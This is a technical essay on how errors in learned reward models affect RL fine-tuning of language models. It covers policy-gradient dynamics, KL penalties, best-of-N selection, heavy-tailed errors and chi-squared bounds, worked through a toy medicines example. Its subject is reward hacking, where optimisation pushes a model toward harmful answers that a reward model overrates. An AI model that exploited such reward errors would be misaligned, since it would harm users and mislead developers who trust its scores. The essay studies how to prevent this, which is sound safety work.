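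I would take the qualitative claim more seriously than the numbers. B and T have no obvious values for a real language model, and an exponential bound is only as reliable as the constants in its exponent. The idea also does not translate directly into practice. When Shang and colleagues weighted an accuracy measure for reward models by the answers' probabilities, the weighted measure did not consistently predict training results better than the unweighted one.

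### Attraction to mediocre answers

If low-scoring and improbable answers gain little probability, it has to go to answers that are reasonably common and score above average, which need not be the best ones. Theorem 1 of Shang and colleagues concerns a prompt with one best answer, one mediocre answer that is better than the initial average, and a set of bad answers that are worse. Every answer has a separate logit. The reward model is perfect in one training run, and in the other its only error is giving the mediocre answer the lowest score.

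The flawed reward model can get the policy to the best answer sooner than the perfect one. Under the perfect reward model, the mediocre answer has a smaller advantage than the best answer but is much more common, so its logit rises faster and the best answer's probability falls. The policy comes to give the mediocre answer almost every time, so nearly every answer receives the same reward and the gradient almost vanishes. Under the flawed reward model, the mediocre answer never has a positive advantage, so probability moves directly to the best answer. The extra time needed under the perfect reward model can be made arbitrarily long by making the best answer's initial probability small enough.

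"Arbitrarily long" describes the limit as the best answer's initial probability, q, approaches zero. The proof shows that the perfect reward model needs time of at least order q^(−14/13) and the flawed one at most order 1/q, so the gap between the bounds grows slowly as q shrinks. Ignoring constants, the bounds differ by a factor of only about 3 when q is one in a million, though the true difference may be larger.

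The theorem is also limited to cases where the bad answers have a total initial probability of at most 10% and the best answer has less than about 1.4%, so the policy must give the mediocre answer nearly nine times in ten before training starts. Earlier work showed that such a policy takes a long time to move away from the mediocre answer. The theorem adds that the policy first becomes far more concentrated on it.

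In simulations with exact gradients, Shang and colleagues give the best answer a reward of 1, the mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. When the learned reward matches these values, the policy concentrates on the mediocre answer and stalls. When the learned reward scores the mediocre answer at −1 instead, the policy moves directly to the best one. The difference in training time grows as the best answer's initial probability falls, and the paper reports similar trends with sampled gradients. In one set-up, the policy stalls even though the mediocre answer starts at 50% and the best at 5%, well outside the theorem's conditions.

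Another experiment tested for the effect by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, on prompts with two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, half-points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When it initially satisfied the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. But in some cases with very unequal starting probabilities, the model learned both constraints quickly from half-points, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

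### When a stall leaves the policy below its fallback

A policy stalled on one answer has roughly that answer's true reward. If that is lower than the fallback's, the policy is worse than the fallback; otherwise the stall only slows its improvement. When the learned reward is correct, a stall can't leave the policy below π0, because its true value never falls during training. In the simulation that starts at 50% and 5%, the initial policy has a true value of 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0, so a stall at 0.8 is a large improvement, though still worse than a previous release with a value of 0.9.

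The harmful counterpart swaps the two rewards. A common answer is truly bad, but the reward model gives it a middling score, above the initial average and below the best answer's. Shang and colleagues point out that this error slows training even though the reward model still ranks the best answer first. It can also lower true value. In their formal version, every answer except the best has the same low true reward, so true value increases with the probability of the best answer, which initially falls.

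The loss there is small because the best answer was initially rare. With rewards between −1 and 1 and an initial probability below 1.4% for the best answer, true value can fall by at most about 0.03. The policy is terrible both before and after training. More generally, a bad answer has to be fairly common at the start for the policy to get stuck on it, and a common bad answer already lowers π0's true value. If it is more common than the best answer and does as much harm as the best answer does good, then π0 was worse than refusing before training began, unless other answers make up the difference.

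The medicines example behaves differently, because there the bad answer has the highest score and the good answer is the one with the middling score. At the start, the bad answer gains on the good one if its push is stronger:

p(0.95 − p) > 0.1(0.45 − p),

which holds when p exceeds about 0.045. (The first step as a whole lowers true value only above 0.048, because the good answer also gains from the refusal.) Once the bad answer has started gaining on the good one it never stops. It gains whenever the ratio of its probability to the good answer's is larger than (0.5 − V̂)/(1 − V̂), and that threshold falls as learned value rises.

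Below 0.045 the good answer gains first. How long its lead lasts depends on p, as integrating the logit equations numerically shows.

| Initial probability of bad answer, p | Initial true value | Highest true value | Falls below refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | about 0.47, near time 90 | near time 200 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | about 0.03, near time 9 | near time 13 |
| 0.06 | −0.01 | −0.01, at the start | below from the start |

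With p = 0.01, attraction to a middling answer protects the developer. The policy moves to the good answer and comes close to the best possible value of 0.5, whereas natural gradient from the same start never gets above about 0.053. The bad answer's probability stays between 1% and about 2% for well over half of the run. It then takes over quickly, and true value drops from about 0.33 to below zero in roughly ten units of time. With p = 0.04 there is hardly any protection, although the good answer gains on the bad one at first. Making the bad answer four times as likely at the start makes the crossing happen about 15 times sooner.

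The same changes in probability can make the policy worse than refusing if the true rewards are different. In this version, p = 0.01 and the learned rewards are unchanged, but the middle-scoring answer is slightly harmful, with a true value of −0.05, and the top-scoring one is excellent, with a true value of 1. The initial policy is now worth 0.005. It becomes worse than refusing at about time 11 and stays worse until about time 170, with a value of around −0.035 for much of that period. Its value then climbs towards 1. A developer who stopped at time 100 would have a policy worse than refusing, even though the reward model ranks the best answer first. Learned value rises identically in both versions, so the developer can't use it to tell which one is under way.

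### The long run

In the original example, the policy ends up giving the bad answer for any nonzero p. Agarwal, Kakade and co-authors proved the general result in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. They showed that softmax policy gradient, with a separate logit for every answer and exact gradients, converges to the highest reward available under the function it trains on, which in fine-tuning is the learned reward.

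The result concerns the limit and gives no bound on how many steps it takes to get close. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) gave such a bound in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, they showed that after t steps the policy's average reward is within 5/(c²t) of the best, where c is the lowest probability that the top-scoring answer has at any point in training. They also proved that no analysis can improve on the 1/t rate by more than a constant factor. The constants can be enormous, as *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) notes.

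In the medicines example with p = 0.01, c is 0.01 and the bound is 50,000/t. The bound guarantees that learned value has reached 0.75 only after 200,000 steps, but the numerical solution reaches that value in about 500. The guarantee that the error is still harmless stops holding before the first step ends. Neither theorem gives useful information about the period in which the policy goes from excellent to dangerous, so a developer would have to find that period by measurement.

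Mei and colleagues illustrate how much the initial policy matters with three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the actions' initial probabilities are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, training converges quickly. When they are instead 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, a nearby start, training behaves quite differently because the action worth 0.9 is five times as likely as the best one. For these rewards, they show that the best action's probability may fall until it is at least four times that of the worst action, after which it can't reach a new low.

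Having more possible answers can also slow training. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) constructs a problem in which gradient ascent, starting from equal probabilities, stays in a suboptimal region for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions. A language model doesn't start from equal probabilities, so its delay depends mainly on how likely the top-scoring answer is at the start.

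Researchers usually treat these delays as a defect to remove. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) traces slow escape to self-trapping around a suboptimal answer, where below-average answers reinforce the dominant one and can make the best answer less likely. Its remedy weights each update by a factor that depends on the answer's advantage and on how surprising the answer was. In one limiting version, the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. Mei and colleagues prove that a bonus for keeping the policy spread out also speeds convergence, but to a policy that keeps some randomness.

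A method that finds rare high-scoring answers sooner helps when those answers are scored correctly, but it will also find rare overrated answers sooner, which makes the policy worse. The delay in finding the overrated answer kept the p = 0.01 policy better than refusing until about time 200. I don't know of a way to speed up only the correctly scored answers without better information about the true reward.

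### What changes when training samples answers

Real training estimates the gradient from sampled answers. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for treating a whole answer as one action, as the theory above does. They tested RLOO, which draws several answers to a prompt and compares each one's score with the average score of the others. They also tested PPO and found that its limit on the size of updates took effect less than 5% of the time on average, so the policy changed slowly from one update to the next. This gives some support to modelling training as many small steps.

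An answer that training never samples contributes nothing directly to the policy's updates. If training samples 40 answers to a prompt over all of training, the chance of drawing a given answer at least once is about 33% if its probability is 0.01, and about 0.4% if its probability is 0.0001. For a single prompt, rare errors therefore seem less risky under sampling than under the exact equation. But if 10,000 prompts each have a different error with probability 0.0001, about 40 of those errors will appear, and updates on them can affect other prompts through the model's shared parameters.

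When training draws a rare answer, the basic sampled version of policy gradient, with a separate logit for each answer, raises that answer's logit by nearly the full step size times its advantage, however rare the answer is. Rarity makes these updates less frequent but not smaller. On average, the sampled updates match the exact equation.

Sampled natural gradient is much more dangerous here than RLOO because it divides its update by the answer's probability, which RLOO does not do. If a bad answer has probability 0.001 and the step size is 0.025, drawing it once would raise its logit by about 24 and multiply its odds by more than ten billion. The policy would give that answer almost every time from then on.

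Sampling can also leave a policy permanently stuck on a mediocre answer. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) ran sampled natural gradient on three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, with initial probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. They varied the baseline, which is the number subtracted from each reward before updating. With a low baseline, most sampled rewards exceed it, so the policy usually becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took. Some of the 15 runs with a low baseline ended at the action worth 0.7, as did some with the baseline that minimises the noise in the gradient. No runs ended there with a higher baseline or with the policy's own average reward as the baseline.

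The same problem occurred with only two actions, worth 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, the share of 100 runs that settled on the worthless action was 5% at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Two runs with the same reward model and starting policy can therefore finish with one better than a fallback and the other worse, so testing one of them wouldn't show what the method does in general.

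Later theory gives stronger guarantees that sampled training eventually reaches the top-scoring answer. According to *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), subtracting the policy's average reward and controlling the step size restores convergence for natural gradient by making updates less aggressive. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that sampled ordinary policy gradient converges with constant step sizes. Sampling noise therefore doesn't permanently protect the policy from an overrated answer that scores highest. The protection may still last long enough in practice, since an answer with probability one in a million takes a million draws, on average, to appear once.

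### Similar answers, and many rare ones

The term for other answers in the logit equation has been zero in every calculation so far. Suppose that in the medicines example the bad answer's probability is only one in a million, but its features have an inner product of 0.5 with the good answer's, perhaps because both are confident and specific. The bad answer's own push is about 0.000001, while the push from the good answer is about 0.02, over 20,000 times as strong. Training on the true reward would produce nearly the same push at first, so the reward error isn't yet the cause. But as the bad answer becomes more common relative to refusals, its own high score has a larger effect on the gradient.

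Similarity between answers can also change whether an error helps or hurts. Shang and colleagues repeated the 1, 0.8 and −1 simulation with different inner products between the best and mediocre answers. When the inner product was negative, the policy stalled for longer than with separate logits, because raising the mediocre answer's logit lowered the best answer's. When it was positive, the two logits rose together and the policy got past the mediocre answer. They also prove that when the two answers are very similar, giving the mediocre one a low score, the error that helped earlier, can prevent the policy from ever becoming near-optimal.

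For some starting points and negative overlaps, the policy never earns more than the mediocre answer's reward, even though its parameters could represent a policy that almost always gives the best answer. The long-run result for separate logits therefore doesn't generally carry over to shared features. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that sampled training with shared features converges at any constant learning rate if the rewards and features meet certain conditions. An overrated answer may therefore be impossible to reach or impossible to avoid, depending on the geometry of the rewards and features, which nobody has measured for a full-size language model.

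Proposition 2 limits the total probability of the mis-scored set, so it gives no protection against a million bad answers with probability 10⁻⁷ each, which together make up 10% of the policy. Almost every long answer is individually rare, including typical ones. Ahmadian and colleagues observe that fine-tuned models concentrate probability on a few tokens at each step, but a 200-token answer whose every token had a probability of 0.9 would still have a probability of only about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

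The more features its members share, the more such a group behaves like one common answer instead of many rare ones. For example, a bad answer with probability 0.1 could be split into 10,000 paraphrases of the same wrong dose, each with probability 0.00001 and a learned reward of 1. With separate logits, each paraphrase has a push of about 0.0000085, and the group falls behind the good answer, whose push is 0.035. If all the paraphrases have the same feature vector, each one receives the pushes of the whole group, which total 0.085. The group then moves exactly as a single answer with probability 0.1 would, and gains on the good answer from the start.

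Paraphrases are surely closer to the second case, since they mean the same thing and a language model produces them with the same parameters. Whether a reward error is rare enough to ignore therefore depends on how often the initial policy gives any version of that wrong answer.

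## What a penalty for leaving the initial policy can and cannot guarantee

Without a penalty, policy gradient in the medicines example ends at the bad answer, no matter how rare that answer was at the start. A KL penalty changes where training ends because the penalty grows as the policy moves away from π0. Whether the policy stays better than its fallback depends on the strength of the penalty, how rare the overrated answers are, and how much the reward model overrates them.

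### The policy that a KL penalty selects

For one prompt, the policy that maximises V̂(π) − β KL(π‖π0) is

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r̂(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*), which is largest when π equals π*. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, credit Korbak and colleagues with pointing this out for reward-model fine-tuning and trace the formula to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s, where π* is called a tilted distribution.

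If one answer scores one point higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by exp(1/β). Halving β squares this multiplier, from about 150 at β = 0.2 to about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The table shows the result in the medicines example when the bad answer starts at p = 0.0001.

| β | Refusal | Good answer | Bad answer | Learned value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 89.99% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
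| 0.20 | 42% | 57% | 0.7% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 0.13 | 16% | 81% | 4% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 5% | 83% | 12% | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 0.08 | 1% | 65% | 34% | 0.66 | −0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 4% | 96% | 0.98 | −0.93 |

The policy is worse than refusing when the harm from bad answers outweighs the benefit from good ones, which means p exp(1/β) > 0.05 exp(0.5/β). Solving for β gives

β < 1/(2 ln(0.05/p)).

The threshold for β is about 0.080 for p = 10⁻⁴ and 0.032 for p = 10⁻⁸. Making the bad answer ten thousand times rarer lets the developer reduce β by a factor of only 2.5, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of p. As β decreases, the policy becomes worse than π0 slightly before β reaches the threshold, at about 0.083 for p = 10⁻⁴.

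Natural gradient without a penalty passes through these same policies. After training for time t from π0, it reaches the KL optimum for β = 1/t. With p = 0.01, the best true value over all β is therefore 0.053, the same peak as before.

Gans proves that if the reward model is exactly right, the KL optimum is at least as good as π0 at any β. The proof relies only on better answers getting larger multipliers, so it extends to any reward model that ranks the answers to each prompt correctly. Such a reward model can still misrank some pairs of policies, but it never misranks π0 and the KL optimum.

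If the learned reward also includes the spurious feature s from Gans's earlier model, with weight 1 − α, answers of a given quality gain an extra factor equal to the average of exp((1 − α)s/β) over those answers. When β is small, the largest values of s dominate this average, so a few extremely confident wrong answers can matter more than the usual relationship between confidence and quality.

### Best-of-N and rare answers

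In the medicines example, best-of-N returns the bad answer whenever that answer appears at least once among the N draws, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. It refuses only if all N draws are refusals. Its true value is

1.5(1 − p)^N − 0.5(0.9 − p)^N − 1.

For small p, this becomes negative when N exceeds about 0.405/p. At that threshold, the bad answer has probability one third, which is enough to cancel the good answer's two thirds.

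| Initial probability p | KL optimum worse than refusing when β is below | Best true value over β | Best-of-N worse than refusing from N = | Best true value over N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.31 | 0.05 | 40 | 0.21 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.080 | 0.37 | 4,055 | 0.49 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.032 | 0.50 | about 40 million | 0.50 |

If the bad answer is ten thousand times rarer, the developer can draw ten thousand times as many answers. Best-of-N can return only answers it has drawn, so it makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was under π0. The KL optimum has no such limit, and the factor by which it multiplies an answer's probability grows exponentially as β falls.

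Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while the KL penalty also depends on their size. If the reward model gave the bad answer 10 points instead of 1, best-of-N would behave the same, but the KL threshold for p = 10⁻⁴ would rise from 0.080 to about 1.5. So if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, best-of-N can't get worse as N grows, however distorted the sizes of the scores are.

Much of the theory relating the two methods assumes that this difference doesn't exist. Khalaf and colleagues make the common assumption that the learned rewards of answers drawn from π0 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which amounts to replacing each score by its rank. They introduce Best-of-Poisson, a version of best-of-N that draws 1 plus a Poisson random number of answers. Under this assumption, its KL divergence from π0 differs by at most 0.007 from that of the KL optimum with the same average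 score. Best-of-Poisson is useful because the KL optimum is hard to sample from directly, since the probability of each next token depends on the scores of every possible continuation.

If the medicines calculation used ranks instead of raw scores, the bad answers would occupy the top 0.01% of ranks and the good answers would come just below them, so the gap between the two would be tiny. The KL optimum would be worse than refusing only when β was below about 2.5p, or 0.00025 for p = 10⁻⁴. This threshold falls in proportion to p, so the rarer the bad answers, the better protected the policy would be, as with best-of-N. The weak protection in the first table therefore comes from combining a KL penalty with raw scores that place a rare answer well above a common one. Without the assumption about ranks, as Wang and colleagues note, best-of-N need not approximate the KL optimum.

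Soft best-of-N draws N answers from the initial policy and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r̂/β), instead of always taking the top scorer. As with ordinary best-of-N, no answer can become more than N times as likely as it was under the initial policy. As N grows with β fixed, the resulting policy approaches the optimum of the KL-penalized objective.

### How best-of-N declines

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-N when the developer knows only the reward model's mean squared error on answers from π0. It proves that best-of-N can achieve the best possible guarantee if N is well chosen and π0 gives reasonable probability to every answer the target policy gives, but that performance degrades once N passes a critical value. In the paper's tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell.

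Khalaf and colleagues go further and state that true reward has at most one turning point as selection grows stronger. Their theorem covers best-of-N and, as stated, any bounded, non-negative true reward. That seems too general. Suppose four kinds of answer, from the lowest score to the highest, have these probabilities and true rewards:

- 0.99, with true reward 0
- 0.0099, with true reward 1
- 0.000099, with true reward 0
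- 0.000001, with true reward 1

As N increases, the average true reward of best-of-N rises from about 0.01 at N = 1 to 0.95 at N = 500, falls to 0.06 at N = 50,000, and rises again to 0.99 at N = 5 million. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N if the average true reward at each score changes direction at most once as the score rises, as it does in the medicines example. Without a condition like this, a developer who has found one peak can't assume there are no others.

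A cruder guarantee holds without any assumption about shape. Suppose the mis-scored answers have total initial probability p and their errors are between 0 and w. Best-of-N then raises the average error by at most (N − 1)wp and never lowers the average learned reward, so the average true value falls by at most (N − 1)wp. With p = 10⁻⁴ and w = 2, best-of-N is guaranteed to remain better than refusing for up to 250 draws. The actual limit is 4,054 draws, but calculating it requires knowing the true values of the other answers.

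### How much a KL penalty lets true value fall

A similar guarantee exists for the KL penalty. The optimum does at least as well on the penalised objective as π0, so its learned gain is at least β KL(π‖π0). A standard inequality, the variational formula for KL divergence, limits how much the average error can grow for a given KL. Combining the two gives

V(π) ≥ V(π0) − β ln Σ π0(y) exp((e(y) − E(π0))/β),

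where E(π0) is the average error under the initial policy. The bound doesn't require training to reach the optimum. It covers any policy whose learned gain is at least β times its KL divergence, and a developer can measure both.

The bound doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the amount subtracted is never negative. If the reward model's largest and smallest errors differ by at most w, fine-tuning can make the policy worse by at most w²/(8β). So if the initial policy beats the fallback by a margin m, a β of at least w²/(8m) ensures that the fine-tuned policy is no worse than the fallback.

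In the medicines example with p = 10⁻⁴, that means a β of about 10, over a hundred times the true threshold. At β = 10, training raises true value only from 0.050 to 0.052. The full formula gives a lower safe β of about 0.26, where the policy's true value is 0.21. But it requires knowing the probability of each size of error under π0, including errors that occur once in ten thousand answers.

### When extreme scores cost almost nothing

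The sum in the bound is infinite at every β when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if learned reward is heavy-tailed under π0, a policy can have arbitrarily high average learned reward with a KL divergence from π0 arbitrarily close to zero.

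When scores have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score while staying close to the initial policy by moving a very small probability to answers with enormous scores. Suppose the chance that an answer from the initial policy scores above t is t⁻³, so that only one answer in 10¹⁸ scores above a million. Raising the share of such answers to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 points to the average, while the KL divergence from the initial policy is only about 0.0003. If scores had an exponential tail instead, with a chance e⁻ᵗ of exceeding t, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10. Getting the same 10-point gain from still higher scores would reduce the divergence further in the heavy-tailed case, but would leave it at about 10 in the exponential case.

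This result is called "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Learned reward can grow without limit while true value approaches a level no higher than the initial policy's. The policy agrees with π0 on all but a tiny share of its answers, so if the harm an answer can do is bounded, the policy's true value approaches V(π0). In the medicines example, that would still be better than refusing. For true value to fall clearly below V(π0), the highest-scoring answers would have to do harm on a scale that grew with their scores.

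A second result in the paper is about selecting only answers that score above a threshold, which resembles best-of-N with a large N. If the error is independent of true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected answers returns to that of π0 as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high score is then almost always due to a very large error, which is unrelated to quality.

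If the reward model's error is independent of true reward, favouring answers with high learned reward can't bring average true reward below π0's, whatever the tails. Among answers with the same error, a higher learned reward means a higher true reward, so any method that favours high scores favours better answers within that group. Independence means that every such group starts with the same average true reward, so the overall average can't fall. This applies to both best-of-N and the KL penalty. For the KL optimum, when it exists, an independent error cancels out, and true value is the same as if the reward model had been perfect.

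In the medicines example, the policy falls below π0 because the reward model's error depends on true reward, not because the error has a heavy tail. The largest error is only 2, but it belongs to the worst answer. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence also explains why earlier experiments found true quality falling under optimisation, even though reward models appear to have light tails.

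Conditions weaker than independence may not ensure large gains. In one of the paper's examples, true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the error averages zero at every level of true reward but is large only when true reward is between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher learned reward then finds answers from that range. The paper gives the limit of true reward as 0, but working through the example gives 1. Either way, true reward stops growing, whereas with an independent light-tailed error it would grow without limit.

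Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed, scores to 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Results on random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. The team also searched directly for high-scoring text. The best they found scored about 1.9 points above the average, but it was so improbable that a policy giving it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 units from the initial policy and gain only about 0.02 points in average score. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the reward model's errors are light-tailed, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

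### A lower bound from correlation

The bound from KL can only limit a loss. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan give one that can certify a gain. Like their definition of reward hacking, it requires the learned reward to correlate positively with the true reward under a base policy, here π0. Write ρ for that correlation, and σ and σ̂ for the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards, all measured under π0. Their theorem is that for any policy π that gives no answer π0 never gives,

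(V(π) − V(π0))/σ ≥ (1/ρ) × [(V̂(π) − V̂(π0))/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²(π‖π0))].

The original is written for tasks with many steps, where χ² compares how often the two policies visit each combination of situation and action. When a model gives one answer to one prompt, this reduces to the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' answer probabilities.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π0, which gives z for the true reward and ẑ for the learned one. The difference D = ẑ − ρz is the part of the learned reward that the true reward doesn't predict, and under π0 it has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². Because D has mean 0 under π0, its average under π is Σ (π(y) − π0(y)) D(y). Each term of that sum is the product of √π0(y) D(y) and (π(y) − π0(y))/√π0(y). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product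 of the two sums of squares, which here are 1 − ρ² and the chi-squared divergence χ². The average of D under π is therefore at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), and replacing D by ẑ − ρz and rearranging gives the theorem.

When p = 10⁻⁴, the correlation in the medicines example is 0.991. For the policy that always gives the good answer, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.39, and the actual gain is 0.45. For the policy that always gives the bad answer, the bound is −1.055 and the actual change is −1.050. When p = 0.01, the correlation is 0.39, and the theorem no longer guarantees a gain even for the policy that always gives the good answer.

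The theorem suggests maximising V̂(π) − λ√χ² with λ = σ̂√(1 − ρ²). Since the penalty is zero at π0, the optimum can't be worse than π0. With p = 0.01, this λ is about 0.16, and the optimum gives the good answer about 83% of the time and the bad answer 17%. Its value is 0.24, compared with 0.04 for π0 and at most 0.053 for any KL optimum.

### Light optimisation, and clipping at zero

A plain chi-squared penalty, with objective V̂(π) − λχ²(π‖π0), makes it easier to see when true value rises. While the penalty is strong, the optimum for one prompt is

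π(y) = π0(y) × [1 + (r̂(y) − V̂(π0))/(2λ)].

An answer's multiplier now rises linearly with its score rather than exponentially. The policy's gain in average true reward over π0 is exactly Cov(r, r̂)/(2λ), with the covariance taken under π0. A lightly optimised policy therefore improves on π0 whenever r and r̂ are positively correlated, however large the individual errors are.

The formula fails when it would give the lowest-scoring answer a negative probability. The true optimum then gives that answer zero probability and divides the probability among the rest, so the covariance over all answers no longer determines the result. With p = 0.01, the probability of refusing reaches zero at λ = 0.03, where the policy is worth 0.25. Weakening the penalty further can only move probability from the good answer to the bad one. Below λ of about 0.009, the policy is worse than refusing, even though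 the correlation under π0 is 0.39.

For small p, that threshold is about 0.75p. A chi-squared penalty therefore protects against a bad answer in proportion to the answer's rarity, as best-of-N does. This is because raising an answer's probability from p to q adds roughly q²/p to the chi-squared divergence, but roughly q ln(q/p) to the KL divergence. With a limit of 1 on the KL divergence, the bad answer can reach about 16% when p = 10⁻⁴ and still 7% when p = 10⁻⁸. With the same limit on the chi-squared divergence, it can reach 1% and 0.01% respectively. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, chi-squared penalties usually did as well as KL penalties or better.

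The protection that *Correlated Proxies* offers depends on knowing the correlation ρ. With p = 10⁻⁴, a developer who had experts judge 1,000 answers from π0 would have a 90% chance of seeing no bad answers. If they saw none, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, the recommended λ would be zero, and the resulting policy would always give the bad answer. The correct correlation is only 0.009 lower, but it gives a λ of about 0.02 and a policy worth 0.49.

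With several prompts, the bound may not be positive for any policy, even when some policy improves both rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such cases for every correlation between 0 and 1. Part of the correlation in these cases comes from differences between prompts, which the policy can't change. The bound still prevents harm there. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard prompt, the learned reward ranked the two answers to each prompt backwards, yet the pooled correlation was 0.98. Any shift towards the higher-scoring answers would increase the theorem's penalty by about twice as much as the learned reward, so the optimum stays at π0.

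For tasks with many steps, the same paper also proves that penalising differences between the policy's choices and the initial policy's, by KL, chi-squared or any similar measure, can't guarantee an improvement. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of entering a bad state that it can never leave. Doubling that chance to 2% changes its choices only slightly, but in the paper's construction, with future rewards discounted by 1% per step, it raises the share of time spent in the bad state from 50% to 67%. This problem affects models that use tools or hold long conversations, but not those that give single answers.

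Chi-squared penalties also hold back excellent but rare answers. Huang and colleagues use a similar penalty when selecting among sampled answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) criticises their method as too conservative in practice, because it rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual.

Some loss is unavoidable if the developer knows only the reward model's average accuracy. Huang and colleagues measure a target policy's distance from π0 by C, its chi-squared divergence from π0 plus 1. They prove that for any selection method and any C of at least 16 that the answers allow, there is a case in which the method falls short of the target by at least ¼√(Cε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error under π0. For example, if the target always gives an answer that has a 1% probability under π0, then C is 100, and with a typical error of 0.1 the shortfall can be at least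 0.25. The bound is on regret relative to the target, so the selected policy may still beat the fallback.

### What a KL penalty needs

The first assumption behind using a KL penalty is that the initial policy is at least as good as the fallback. If it is worse, the penalty keeps the trained policy close to one the developer should not deploy. With p = 0.2, the medicines policy starts at −0.15, and no value of β makes it better than refusing.

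The penalty can instead measure distance from the fallback, which works if the fallback is a previous release that gives many different answers. This fails if the fallback always refuses, because every other policy is then infinitely far from it in KL. Mixing refusals into π0 doesn't help either, because it makes good and bad answers rarer by the same factor and leaves the threshold for β unchanged. The developer has to improve the initial policy's ratio of good answers to bad ones before applying the penalty.

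A policy that is sound on average can also be unsound on particular prompts. Training normally uses the same β for every prompt, and the optimum on each prompt depends on that prompt's probabilities and scores. At β = 0.1, the medicines policy is better than refusing if p = 10⁻⁴ and worse if p = 0.01. A developer could vary β by prompt, but would have to know on which prompts errors are more common.

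The second assumption is that errors are bounded, or at least light-tailed. Measurements by Kwa and colleagues partly answer the objection that errors may be heavy-tailed, and capping the learned reward answers it more directly. In the medicines example, a cap of 0.5 would give the good and bad answers the same learned reward. The KL optimum would then beat refusing at every β if p were below 0.05, and its value would approach about 0.50 when p = 10⁻⁴.

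But that cap works only because 0.5 happens to be the good answer's score, and a cap also removes any real differences above it. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, capping a stock-trading agent's reward would make it insensitive to the size of very large gains and losses. Bounded errors ensure only that some β is safe. They aren't sufficient by themselves, since the errors in the medicines example never exceed 2.

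A developer who sets β by watching learned reward will choose it too small, because learned reward keeps rising all the way to the bad answer. The threshold depends on p through a logarithm, so a moderate safety factor covers a very large mistake about rarity. With the scores in the medicines example, a developer who believed that p was 10⁻⁸ when it was really 10⁻⁴ would need to multiply the threshold by only 2.5 to be safe. The threshold is much more sensitive to the scores, since it is proportional to the gap between the overrated answer and the good one. If the gap were 5 points instead of 0.5, the safe β would be ten times as large. To choose β with confidence, the developer therefore needs to know how highly the reward model can score a harmful answer, including answers that π0 almost never gives.

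## Measured cases of models that ended below their starting point

An experiment can show that training left a model worse than it began only if it scores the model before and after on something other than the reward it was trained to raise. Many published results show only that true quality rose and then fell. Training went on too long in those cases, but the final model may still have been better than the starting one.

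Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan provide the clearest measurements of policies that ended below their starting point. They report the true reward of both the base policy and the trained policy in every setting. Two older experiments at OpenAI established the rise-and-fall pattern, but they give less direct evidence of whether policies ended below their starting point.

### Summaries optimised too far

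*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) reports the only one of these experiments that used human judgments to measure true reward. The initial policy was a 1.3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model was the same size and was trained on human comparisons of summaries. The team trained a range of policies using PPO with KL penalties of different strengths, then asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

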